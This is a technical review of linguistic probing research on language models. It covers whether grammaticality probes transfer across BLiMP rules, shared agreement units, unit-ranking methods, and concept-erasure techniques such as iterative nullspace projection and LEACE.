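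Mutual information is the wrong quantity for studying transfer between properties because it doesn't measure whether they share directions or units. Testing that requires a restricted probe. A strong probe is more useful for a negative result. If even a multilayer probe can't read negation from the tense units, those units probably contain little information about it.

### Information that a network doesn't need

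A network can also retain a property that its training never required. As mentioned earlier, probes could still read tense from the sentence encoders that Ravichander and colleagues trained only on past-tense main verbs. The encoders' task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they had 69,652 training pairs. The researchers also ran the experiment with the number of the subject and of the object, and each time they compared the encoders with others trained on equally many ordinary pairs:

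| Property | Accuracy, property constant in training | Accuracy, ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 78–83% | 80–83% |
| Number of the subject | 76–80% | 77–82% |
| Number of the object | 72–75% | 73–76% |

The probe's test sentences did not contain the words that carried the property in its training sentences, so memorising those words can't explain the scores. When the encoders started from random instead of pretrained word vectors and were trained with the property held constant, the probes still scored 61% to 71%, above the 50% expected from guessing.

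One weakness is that the automatic rule used to select the sentences matched the tense labels of an established test only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data. An artificial task avoids this problem. The network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance.

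Probe capacity wasn't the main reason for this result. Probes with 10 to 1,000 units per layer all beat chance, and larger ones were not consistently better. Shrinking the network's own representation lowered the probe's accuracy, perhaps because a small network has less room for irrelevant information.

This limits what refitted transfer between whole networks can show. If we train a network to recognise tense and a new probe then reads negation from it, the network may have kept information about negation that was already in its input. A better comparison would be a network of the same size, with the same starting word vectors, trained on a task unrelated to either property.

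## Does a probe for one grammatical rule work on another?

In larger language models, a probe for one grammatical rule often works on another, although usually with modest accuracy. The main evidence comes from Li and Kim's mass-mean probes. Probe capacity probably doesn't explain their results, because the probes are frozen and never trained on the second rule.

A probe that detected only violations of one grammatical rule would score at chance on another. For example, suppose we fit a probe on agreement errors such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" and test it on misplaced uses of "ever", as in "The truck has ever tipped over". None of the test sentences has an agreement error, so a pure agreement detector would give them all the same answer and be right half the time. To score higher, the probe must respond to something the two kinds of error have in common.

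### Minimal pairs and sentence regions

The English sentences in the main experiment come from *BLiMP* (2019), a collection of 67 datasets with 1,000 minimal pairs each. A program generated the pairs from linguists' templates. These are examples for five of the rules:

| Rule | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
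| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |

Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any", which normally need a negation or a similar context. Binding rules determine what a pronoun can refer to, and islands are phrases that a question word can't be moved out of.

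Minimal pairs keep most of the sentence constant, but a probe can still pass some of these tests by recognising single words. In the dataset with the truck, "ever" appears only in the ungrammatical sentences. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate classifier for each dataset on a plain average of context-free word vectors. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier) was above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 datasets. Testing a probe on a different rule makes this shortcut much less useful, because learning to spot "ever" does not help a probe with "that chairs".

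Li and Kim used the 40 datasets whose annotations mark the word where the error becomes clear. They call this word the critical region ("disgusts" in the first example). The pre-critical region is the token just before it ("casseroles"), and the final region is the closing punctuation. For each dataset and region, they fitted a probe to the model's last layer on 1,600 sentences and tested it on all 40 datasets. They repeated this 100 times with different samples of sentences.

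### What counts as a successful probe

By their definition, a probe is successful if its average accuracy is at least 5 points higher than that of probes with shuffled labels and the difference is significant. A probe with 55% accuracy can therefore count as successful. If the scores follow bell curves with the threshold midway between them, 55% accuracy means that the average scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.57.

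The significance test adds little to the 5-point margin, because it compares averages over 100 runs. Suppose shuffled-label probes average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. About one in six single runs would reach 55% by luck, but a real probe that averaged 55% would easily pass the test.

The near-null scores in the pre-critical region, which Li and Kim used to justify the margin, are a weaker check than they seem. In many pairs, the sentences are identical up to the critical word, so a left-to-right model gives them identical vectors there. Any probe then gives both sentences the same label, which is correct for exactly one of them. Only datasets whose sentences differ earlier can show how often false successes occur.

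### The 40-by-40 transfer matrix

In the final region, the share of successful cells ranged from 7.8% in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, to 94.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the average over the 25 models was 56%. Model size accounted for 59% of the variance between models. Probes also succeeded in the critical region, so the signal appears as soon as the error does. Fewer cells were successful there than in the final region, but the successful probes were more accurate.

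When Li and Kim left out the cells in which both datasets concern the same phenomenon, the success rate fell by an average of only 4.1 points in the critical region and 2.2 in the final one. They interpret this as evidence that the signal is general. But the 40 datasets cover 11 phenomena, and only 212 of the 1,600 cells (13%) pair two datasets from the same one, so leaving those cells out can't change the average much. The drops imply that the success rate is about 31 points higher within a phenomenon than between phenomena in the critical region, and about 17 points higher in the final one.

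Probes were also more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by 14.0 points in the critical region and 6.6 in the final one. The gap may be smaller in the final region because the vector at the critical word mostly reflects the particular error, while the vector at the end of the sentence reflects more generally that something was wrong.

The success rate between phenomena, about 54% in the final region, is better evidence of generality than the small drop. That rate includes closely related rules, such as the types of agreement that share units in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. But only 152 of the 1,388 cells between phenomena test a probe for one type of agreement on another. Even if all of those succeeded, the rate for the remaining cells would be nearly half.

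Transfer can be uneven even between cases of a single rule. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) studied nine contexts that allow "any" or "ever", such as negation and questions. They trained BERT to classify sentences from eight of the contexts as acceptable or unacceptable, then tested it on the ninth. The correlation between its predictions and the correct labels was above 0.9 when the ninth context was negation or conditionals, but only 0.58 when it was simple questions. Because they adjusted the whole model during training, these results show more about what BERT can learn from examples than about a direction it already had.

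### Similar sentences

The BLiMP datasets might resemble each other in ways unrelated to grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that their templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety.

Li and Kim measured how similar each pair of datasets was in sentence length, vocabulary and average representation. Accuracy was correlated with all three measures in the critical and final regions. After they removed these effects with a regression, accuracy was still well above the null. Such a regression can correct only for the linear effects of the similarities it includes.

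Another of their experiments gives more convincing evidence. Its training sentences didn't come from templates, so the probes couldn't have succeeded by learning a quirk that BLiMP's templates share. They fitted a probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, which illustrate many different rules, and tested it on all 67 BLiMP datasets. The success rate ranged from 13% in Pythia-14M to 94% in Qwen3-14B. In every model except Pythia-14M, the probe succeeded on at least 27 datasets.

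### String probability

Ungrammatical sentences tend to be less probable than grammatical ones, so the probes might just be separating probable sentences from improbable ones. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why using probability this way would not work very well. A sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. The two sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same message, so the more probable one is usually the grammatical one. When sentences are unrelated, their messages often affect probability much more than their grammar does. For example, "The dogs is outside" may be far more probable than a long, correct sentence about medieval tax law. Using 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, Hu and colleagues confirmed that probability is poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical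 sentences when they are unpaired.

Li and Kim tested the explanation by reversing the usual correlation between grammaticality and probability in the training data. They took ungrammatical examples from the most probable fifth of the sentences and grammatical ones from the least probable fifth, always using datasets other than the one they tested. A probe that relied only on probability would learn the wrong sign and tend to score below 50%. But each model's average accuracy changed by only between −3.2 and +6.1 points. Strengthening the usual correlation changed it by between −2.6 and +1.5 points. Except in the smallest models, nearly all probes that had succeeded before the reversal still did.

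This is strong evidence that the probes don't depend on the probability of the whole sentence, but it doesn't rule out that they respond to how unexpected a single word is in its context. "The dogs is outside" has a high overall probability because it is short and uses common words, but "is" is much less likely than "are" after "The dogs". A probe could respond to the unexpected "is" and pass the test.

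### Plausibility, truth and imageability

A sentence can also be odd without being ungrammatical. Li and Kim tested the grammaticality probes on 26 datasets labeled for other qualities. Six contrast events by how plausible or conceivable they are, 11 contain true and false statements, and nine use human ratings such as how easy a sentence is to picture. Grammaticality probes succeeded on these datasets in 11.2% of cases, and probes for these qualities succeeded on grammaticality in 11.5%. The success rate from one grammaticality dataset to another was 56%.

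Models may still represent the other qualities despite the low figures. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) also used differences between average representations, and found directions that distinguish categories such as improbable and impossible events better than the models' output probabilities do.

However, 11% could understate the overlap for two reasons. Li and Kim found that the successes were concentrated in a few datasets, so transfer to those may be much stronger than average. For example, if all the successes fell on six of the 26 datasets, the success rate there would be 49%. Their definition of success also counts only scores above the null, although the sign is arbitrary when the two properties differ. A probe that strongly separated sentences by how easy they are to picture would count as a failure if the sign was reversed.

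Another test used SCaMP, a collection of grammatical contrasts with a plausible and an implausible version of each dataset. In the implausible version, every sentence, grammatical or not, combines verbs with unsuitable nouns, as in "The table drank the idea". A probe that only detected whether a sentence was odd should fail there, because every sentence is odd. But probes fitted on plausible sentences lost an average of only 1.1 points of accuracy on the implausible ones, and 90% of the successful probes remained successful. A probe that measured degrees of oddness could still do well on this test, since a sentence that is both implausible and ungrammatical is odder than one that is only implausible.

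### Subtracting a shared direction

Because some transfer to the other qualities remained, Li and Kim removed the shared part from the grammaticality probes. Let θ be the direction of a grammaticality probe and φ the direction of a probe for another property, such as plausibility. The part of θ that points along φ is its projection onto φ, and subtracting it gives

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

where ‖φ‖² is φ·φ, the squared length of φ.

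Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and grammaticality shifts the first while plausibility mainly shifts the second. Let θ = (4, 3) and φ = (1, 2). Then θ·φ = 10 and ‖φ‖² = 5, so we subtract 2φ = (2, 4) and get θ′ = (2, −1). For a mass-mean probe, φ is the difference between the average representations of plausible and implausible sentences. Since θ′·φ = 2 − 2 = 0, the new probe gives both averages the same score, but it still puts a weight of 2 on the number that grammaticality shifts.

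If we instead project out the direction for another grammatical rule, say (4, 2), the result is (−0.4, 0.8). The weight on grammaticality falls from 4 to −0.4, and the probe loses nearly all of its signal, because both directions consist mostly of grammaticality.

Li and Kim subtracted the average direction of all 26 other datasets and, in a separate test, the single direction most similar to θ. The second test is useful because subtracting an average makes the score differences cancel only on average, so a probe could still separate true from false statements if it made the opposite error elsewhere. In both tests, the probes performed almost as well as before, with the largest losses in small models. When they instead subtracted the average of 26 grammaticality directions, the probes' performance fell to chance.

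The fall to chance confirms that the subtraction can remove a signal. Whether it is also evidence of a direction shared between rules depends on where the 26 directions come from. If each comes from a single dataset, averaging largely cancels the parts specific to each rule and leaves mostly the shared part. But Li and Kim describe them as directions from probes for other test datasets, and in the probability experiment such probes use sentences pooled from all datasets except the one under test. If the same is true here, all 26 directions come from nearly the same sentences, and subtracting their average would remove almost the entire probe even if every rule had its own direction. The transfer matrix doesn't have this problem, because each of its probes comes from one dataset.

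### Probes trained on damaged sentences

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested a similar idea without training on particular grammatical rules. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies, and tested it on BLiMP.

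Across six models, the probe's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for the sentence's length-adjusted probability. Li and Kim's successful English probes were 66.6% accurate in their five best models, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73 by the same bell-curve calculation as above. Li and Kim attribute their generally lower accuracy to using a simpler probe and not choosing the best layer.

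The results varied a lot between rules, as these AUROC values for Gemma-2-9B show:

| Rule | Probe | Sentence probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Negative polarity items | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Binding | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Island effects | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Transfer also worked in the opposite direction. Probes trained on BLiMP separated damaged from original sentences with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98. A sentence with several missing or misplaced words is easy to recognise in many ways, so these scores are less impressive than they seem.

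As in Li and Kim's study, probability and plausibility don't seem to explain the scores. On BLiMP and on a collection of sentences from the linguistics literature, the correlation between probe score and sentence probability was only 0.23 to 0.47. The probe did better than sentence probability on grammar but worse at telling plausible from implausible sentences. A second probe could predict sentence probability from the last token's vector with an R² of 0.51 to 0.68, so the vectors contain information about probability, but the grammaticality probe apparently makes limited use of it.

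### Other languages

Li and Kim also tested five of their best models on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. In all of these languages, probes fitted on one dataset worked on a different dataset in the same language. The successful probes had an average accuracy of 61.4%. When Li and Kim fitted the probes on English instead, the success rate fell only slightly in the two Llama models but drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Many probes transferred between languages, but no language pair is guaranteed to work in every model.

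Wang and colleagues found that an English probe transferred better than probes trained on other languages. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe trained on damaged English sentences had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.68 on six other languages. Probes trained on one of those six and tested on another scored between 0.49 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the model's representations because it dominates the model's training text. But the English probe also had far more varied training data. The other probes were trained on existing test collections, some with fewer than 10,000 sentences, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the language from that of the probe's training data.

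### A common property as the source of transfer

This transfer is less surprising than transfer from tense to negation would be, because all of these datasets use the same labels, "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". If a model represents ungrammaticality in general, a probe trained on any one kind of error can learn to use that representation.

We can describe this by splitting each probe's direction into a common part and a part specific to the rule:

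θ_A = c + a, θ_B = c + b

If c, a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between θ_A and θ_B is 0.5. If the classes are also round clouds two standard deviations apart, a probe for rule A has an AUROC of 0.92 on rule A and 0.76 on rule B. A shared property would therefore produce the main pattern in Li and Kim's matrix, where transfer is widespread but probes do best on the phenomenon they were trained on.

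Tense and negation share no such label, so these results are not evidence that a model represents them along overlapping directions. They do suggest another explanation to check when a probe for one property works on a seemingly unrelated one, which is that both properties may correlate with a third. For example, past-tense and negated sentences might both tend to contain an auxiliary verb. A researcher could compute a direction for auxiliaries from sentences in which tense and negation are constant, subtract it from the tense direction, and test on negation again. If the transfer disappeared, auxiliaries would probably explain it.

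The common property in the grammaticality experiments is less clear. The controls are evidence that it isn't whole-sentence probability, and weaker evidence that it isn't general oddness. They don't show whether the model represents something like a linguist's notion of grammaticality or a narrower signal, such as a mismatch between a word's form and the words before it.

### Does the model use this direction?

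Li and Kim tested what can be read from a model, without changing its activations while it ran. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) used sparse autoencoders to change activations in six models. They looked for features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentence of a BLiMP pair, set those features to zero, and measured how the probabilities of both sentences changed.

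If the features detect violations, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave grammatical ones nearly unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. Removing them made ungrammatical sentences significantly more probable for 6 to 13 of the 13 phenomena tested, depending on the model. But it usually changed the probability of grammatical sentences too. Only one phenomenon in GPT-2, and none in the other five models, met all three conditions with significant effects. Hardy and Padó also found no features that were consistently shared across all phenomena.

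This is evidence against a dedicated set of features that detects every kind of violation, but it is compatible with a shared direction. A direction can be spread across many autoencoder features, as tense and voice were in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues. Hardy and Padó suggest that the autoencoders may have missed the relevant features, or that those features may be spread across several layers.

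Good separation also doesn't guarantee that a direction will steer the model well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. The mass-mean direction separated the cases best, but adding it to the activations raised the study's measure of successful steering only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four logistic regression directions, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 0.530. But in Marks and Tegmark's truth experiments, the mass-mean direction was much better for steering than logistic regression, so the type of probe alone doesn't predict how well a direction will steer.

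Comparisons between models are no more encouraging. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared 32 models and found that the accuracy of probes for sentence structure did not predict how often a model scored the grammatical sentence higher in BLiMP. Those probes detect grammatical links between words rather than whether a sentence is grammatical, so the result doesn't apply directly to Li and Kim's direction. A more direct test would steer a model along a direction fitted only on agreement errors and measure whether this also changes how it scores sentences with a misplaced "ever" relative to correct ones.

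## Do different grammatical categories share units and directions?

Different types of agreement share some units in the models tested so far, but it is unclear how much of the overlap is specific to agreement. There is weaker evidence that categories such as verbs and auxiliaries share directions. To look for sharing, researchers compare the units that respond most to each grammatical rule, or remove one category from the representations and check whether another becomes harder to decode. Neither method requires scoring a frozen probe on a second property.

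### Units that respond to agreement errors

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied all 67 BLiMP datasets in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit in this study is one number in the vector that a layer outputs. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, has 28 layers that each output 3,072 numbers, for a total of 86,016 units.

For each dataset, the researchers recorded every unit's activation at the last token of each sentence and took its absolute value. They then compared each unit's average absolute activation in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, relative to its spread, and kept the 1% of units that scored highest on this comparison (860 in Llama).

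To check whether this selection is repeatable, they split each dataset in half and selected units from each half separately. The two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the dataset, while random selections would share 1%. The overlap was also 1% when they used only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The selected units therefore respond to a real difference between the two kinds of sentence. That difference need not be grammatical, because in some datasets a single word such as "ever" distinguishes the two kinds in both halves.

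They also switched the selected units off and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence of a new pair the higher probability. These are the average losses in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Units switched off | Selected units | Random units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1%, set to the average activation | 7.9 | 5.8 |

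The selected units clearly matter more than random ones in the first two rows, but the difference is smaller in the others. The average in the last row is a single number for all units, so it can be far from a particular unit's usual value. The models also differed a lot. When the researchers set 1% of units to zero, Gemma-3-4B lost 20.9 points and DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost only 0.8.

Across all 2,211 pairs of datasets, the overlap between the selected units ranged from 0.05% to 86%, and was highest for two datasets on determiner-noun agreement. Datasets on different types of agreement (subject-verb, determiner-noun, and agreement between a word like "himself" and the noun it refers to) shared 15% to 23% of their units on average. Agreement datasets shared only 6% to 8% with datasets on other phenomena. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 datasets, although one unit in Gemma was in the top 1%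 for 52.

This can be consistent with Li and Kim's finding that probes for one rule often work on an unrelated one. A direction can be spread thinly over thousands of units, so that the top 1% contains only a small part of it. Conversely, shared units don't guarantee transfer. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two units equally but are perpendicular, so a probe along one might not detect a property encoded along the other.

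### How much of the overlap is specific to agreement?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the agreement units also respond to changes in meaning. They replaced a noun or a verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the sentences were still grammatical. The units that responded most to these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. This is somewhat lower than the 15% to 23% overlap between types of agreement, and the researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax.

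The overlap with word replacements is 13.3%, about twice the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. An explanation based on agreement alone would not predict this. Some of the shared units may respond to an unexpected noun or verb, whether the problem is its ending or its meaning.

The location of the units could also account for part of the overlap. In a separate search, the researchers found that the units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers, while those for islands and ellipsis were mostly in the first layers. If two sets of selected units in Llama were both entirely within the last three layers, they would share about 9% of their units by chance. A fairer baseline would use random units from the same layers as the selected ones.

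Two details of the method could inflate the overlap further. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a position with a large value in one layer tends to have a large value in the next, and the method can count a single shared position as several shared units. The method also takes absolute values, so it counts a unit as shared even if the unit is strongly positive for one rule and strongly negative for another.

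The researchers repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese with Gemma. Agreement categories again showed some of the largest gaps between within-category and cross-category overlap. English agreement units overlapped by 10% with the Russian ones and by 2% with the Chinese ones. Across 57 languages, syntactically similar languages shared more units for subject-verb agreement. Similar languages often share vocabulary too, which might explain part of this.

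Even if the overlap is real, the shared units may not serve the same function for each type of agreement. The researchers switched off the units for a rule and tested the model on that rule. They did not report switching off the units for subject-verb agreement and testing determiner-noun agreement, and they describe their evidence on shared units as mainly correlational.

### Unit rankings depend on the method

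The overlap could also depend on how the units are ranked. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three ways of ranking the 768 units in multilingual BERT's word vectors: by the weights of a linear probe, by the performance of a probe that assumes Gaussian distributions, and by the differences between class averages, which requires no probe.

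When units were ranked by class averages, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 units for grammatical number, compared with 13 expected by chance. The bell-curve ranking rarely showed such consistency between languages. A researcher's conclusion about whether two languages mostly share their number units could therefore depend on the ranking. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a method close to the ranking by class averages, which seems to favour overlap in this comparison.

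Researchers usually check a ranking of units by training a probe on only the top ones, but the score also depends on the type of probe. Antverg and Belinkov tested 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of them, one type of probe did better with random or deliberately reversed rankings than the other type did with its own best ranking.

Low-ranked units can contain almost as much information as high-ranked ones. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) ranked all the units in BERT by their importance for part of speech. A new probe reached 96.0% accuracy with the top 5% of units and 94.9% with the bottom 5%. So refitted transfer has to be compared with the accuracy of a new probe trained on other units.

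A ranking that is good for probes can also be bad at finding the units the model uses. The bell-curve ranking found the best small sets of units for probes, but it was usually the worst guide to changing the model's predictions. How researchers change the units also matters. When Antverg and Belinkov set the top 50 units for Spanish gender to zero in an early layer, only 1% of the model's predictions became wrong. When they instead moved the same units towards the average for the other gender, 49% of the predictions were wrong, and in 37% of all cases the model predicted the right word with the wrong gender. DeepSeek's small loss in the agreement study is therefore only weak evidence that its selected units are unimportant.

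### Subtracting the average of a category

The experiments by Starace and colleagues, who subtract the average vector of one category from the words of another, concern directions instead of single units. Their multilayer probe assigned one of 17 parts of speech to each word, with 95.6% accuracy on RoBERTa. These are some of the relative changes in accuracy after the subtraction:

| Average subtracted | Category tested | Change in accuracy |
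| --- | --- | --- |
| Auxiliaries | Verbs | −53% |
| Verbs | Auxiliaries | −11% |
| Determiners | Nouns | −2% |
| Adverbs | Adverbial modifiers | −97% |

The last row is for a second probe, which labels the grammatical relation between two words. Subtracting random vectors had little effect on the part-of-speech probe.

Starace and colleagues conclude that the model encodes related categories jointly. They suggest that the effect is larger in one direction because auxiliaries modify verbs, but usually not the other way around. However, subtracting the average for determiners hardly affected nouns, even though determiners modify nouns. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern isn't consistent and that a missing effect does not rule out joint encoding.

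Correlated labels probably explain the result for adverbs, since most adverbs are adverbial modifiers. They might also explain a difference between languages that surprised the researchers. In a multilingual model, subtracting the average pronoun reduced accuracy on subjects by 56% in English, 5% in Italian and 2% in Greek. Italian and Greek speakers usually leave out subject pronouns, so a pronoun is much less likely to be a subject in those languages.

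Choenni and Shutova (2020) introduced the method in *Cross-neutralising*, where they subtracted the average representation of a whole language. They trained probes to predict features of a language from its sentences, such as whether a possessor comes before or after the noun. In multilingual BERT, subtracting the Spanish average reduced accuracy on this feature by an average of 50 percentage points for languages with the same order as Spanish, but changed it by only 1 point for other languages. They concluded that the model encodes such features jointly across languages. However, all sentences in a language have the same label, so the probe may have learned to recognise groups of related languages.

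### Does subtraction remove information?

Subtracting the same vector from every representation doesn't remove any information, since adding it back restores the originals exactly. For a linear probe with direction w and constant b, subtracting a vector u gives

w·(h − u) + b = (w·h + b) − w·u

Every score falls by the same amount, w·u, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. The AUROC doesn't change, and a new probe could do exactly as well as the old one by learning a different constant. A new multilayer probe could also match the old one if its first layer includes adjustable constants.

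Suppose a linear verb detector gives verbs an average score of 5, auxiliaries 4 and nouns 1, with a threshold of 3. Subtracting the average auxiliary vector from every word's vector lowers all scores by 4 (if the bias b is zero), so verbs now average 1 and the detector misses them. But verbs still score 4 points higher than nouns on average, and a threshold of −1 would separate them as before.

This could also explain the lopsided results for verbs and auxiliaries. The effect on a category depends on how far the subtracted vector lowers its score and how close its words were to the boundary. Either factor can differ between the two categories, even if the model doesn't distinguish them in this way.

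Two findings from Choenni and Shutova fit this account. When predicting how a language forms yes-no questions, the probe always gave Spanish the wrong label, "question particle". Subtracting the Spanish average also lowered accuracy for languages that do use a question particle. If the Spanish average lies on the "question particle" side of the probe's boundary, subtracting it moves every language towards the other side, so languages that do use a question particle can cross the boundary and be mislabelled. Choenni and Shutova instead concluded that the model encodes the wrong value for Spanish.

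Moving vectors across the probe's boundary can also correct its classification of languages that it had wrongly placed on the "question particle" side. For this feature, accuracy rose by an average of 26 points for languages with the same true value as Spanish. Choenni and Shutova suggest that improvements elsewhere in their results come from removing noise, but moving vectors in this way would have the same effect.

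The large effects in the table above show that the average auxiliary vector has a sizeable component along the directions the verb probe uses. Some of this component may be common to all word vectors rather than specific to auxiliaries. Random vectors can't control for this, since they rarely point along any direction that affects the probe's output. Subtracting the average of all word vectors would be a better control.

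### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

Erasure methods are meant to make a property unreadable even for a newly trained probe. One of the best known is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). To remove tense, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Train a linear probe for tense, with direction w.
2. Subtract from each representation its projection onto w, as Li and Kim did with probe directions. This gives a new representation h′.
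3. Train a new probe on the changed representations and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

After the second step, w·h′ is zero for every sentence, so the old probe can't distinguish past from present. Unlike subtracting a fixed vector, this removes a different amount from each sentence, and that amount can't be recovered from the result. More than one round is often necessary because past and present sentences may still differ along other directions.

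Elazar and colleagues use this method in amnesic probing, which tests whether a model relies on a property. They remove the property from the representations and measure how much the model's word predictions get worse. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. If removing 20 tense directions hurts predictions much more than removing 20 random ones, losing 20 dimensions doesn't fully explain the damage.

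The random directions don't control for correlated properties, though. Kumar and colleagues' lemma implies that the tense directions may also encode some information about negation, which removing random directions would hardly affect. Removing the directions of another real property would be a stricter control.

### LEACE

Iterative projection can remove much more than it needs to. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) in 2023 to avoid this. LEACE relies on the fact that a linear probe can't learn a property if both classes have the same average representation. In that case, any linear probe gives both classes the same average score. The usual training loss is convex, so a class's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score, and a probe that gave this score to every sentence would do at least as well. A multilayer probe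 might still detect the property from other differences, such as how widely each class is spread.

LEACE makes the averages equal in one pass. First, it rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then projects out the difference between the class averages and undoes the rescaling. If μ is the overall average, Σ the covariance matrix and δ = μ₁ − μ₀ the difference between the averages for past and present, the result is

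h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction estimates how far a sentence lies towards the past, and the formula moves the sentence's representation back along δ by that amount. The fraction averages exactly 1 higher for past sentences than for present ones, so the adjustment makes the average past and present representations equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear adjustment makes them equal with a smaller average squared change to the representations.

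The two methods can affect a second property very differently. In the toy case with tense and negation arrows 60 degrees apart, LEACE subtracts the tense arrow from past sentences and adds it to present ones, which leaves negation intact. Iterative projection with logistic regression first removes the direction perpendicular to the negation arrow. All sentences then lie on a single line, along which tense still has an AUROC of 0.75. If the researcher runs a second round to remove the remaining tense information, that round removes the line, and negation is lost too.

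### What a loss proves when the labels are correlated

If tense and negation labels are correlated, no method can remove all linear information about tense and leave negation untouched. Suppose 70% of past sentences and 30% of present ones are negated. While negation is intact, a negation probe's average score is higher for past sentences than for present ones, so that score alone helps to predict tense. Removing tense completely requires removing this difference, which changes the negation scores.

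We can calculate the damage in a simple case where the model represents the two properties separately. Each sentence has one number for tense and one for negation. Each is 1 or −1 plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5. After applying LEACE to tense, a negation probe has these accuracies:

| Label agreement | Before removing tense | After removing tense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |
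| 70% | 98% | 91% |
| 90% | 98% | 66% |

At 90% agreement, the probe loses 32 points even though tense and negation have perpendicular directions. Training a new negation probe wouldn't help in this example, because the remaining sentences lie on a single line. The loss could easily be mistaken for evidence that tense and negation are encoded jointly.

A researcher can avoid this by computing the removal on sentences with balanced tense and negation labels. If negation then becomes harder to read, the two properties probably overlap in the representations, although a third property that correlates with both could still be responsible. If negation doesn't become harder to read, that isn't evidence that the directions are perpendicular, because LEACE left negation intact in the toy case even though the directions were 60 degrees apart.

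### What single neurons represent

If models assigned concepts to units arbitrarily, two types of agreement might share units by accident. Many researchers have believed something like this happens in neurons. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in an image model. Several 2026 studies dispute this view for language models.

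In these studies, a neuron is a hidden unit inside one of the model's feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs), which process each token separately between the steps that combine information from different tokens. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap explain that each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the representation. The units in the agreement study are positions in that representation. Hundreds of thousands of neurons add to the same few thousand positions, so a position can mix many concepts even if each neuron represents only one.

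*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata notes that these numbers depend on how one defines a single job and how heavily one weights weak activations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its contribution is the same even though the inputs have little in common. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

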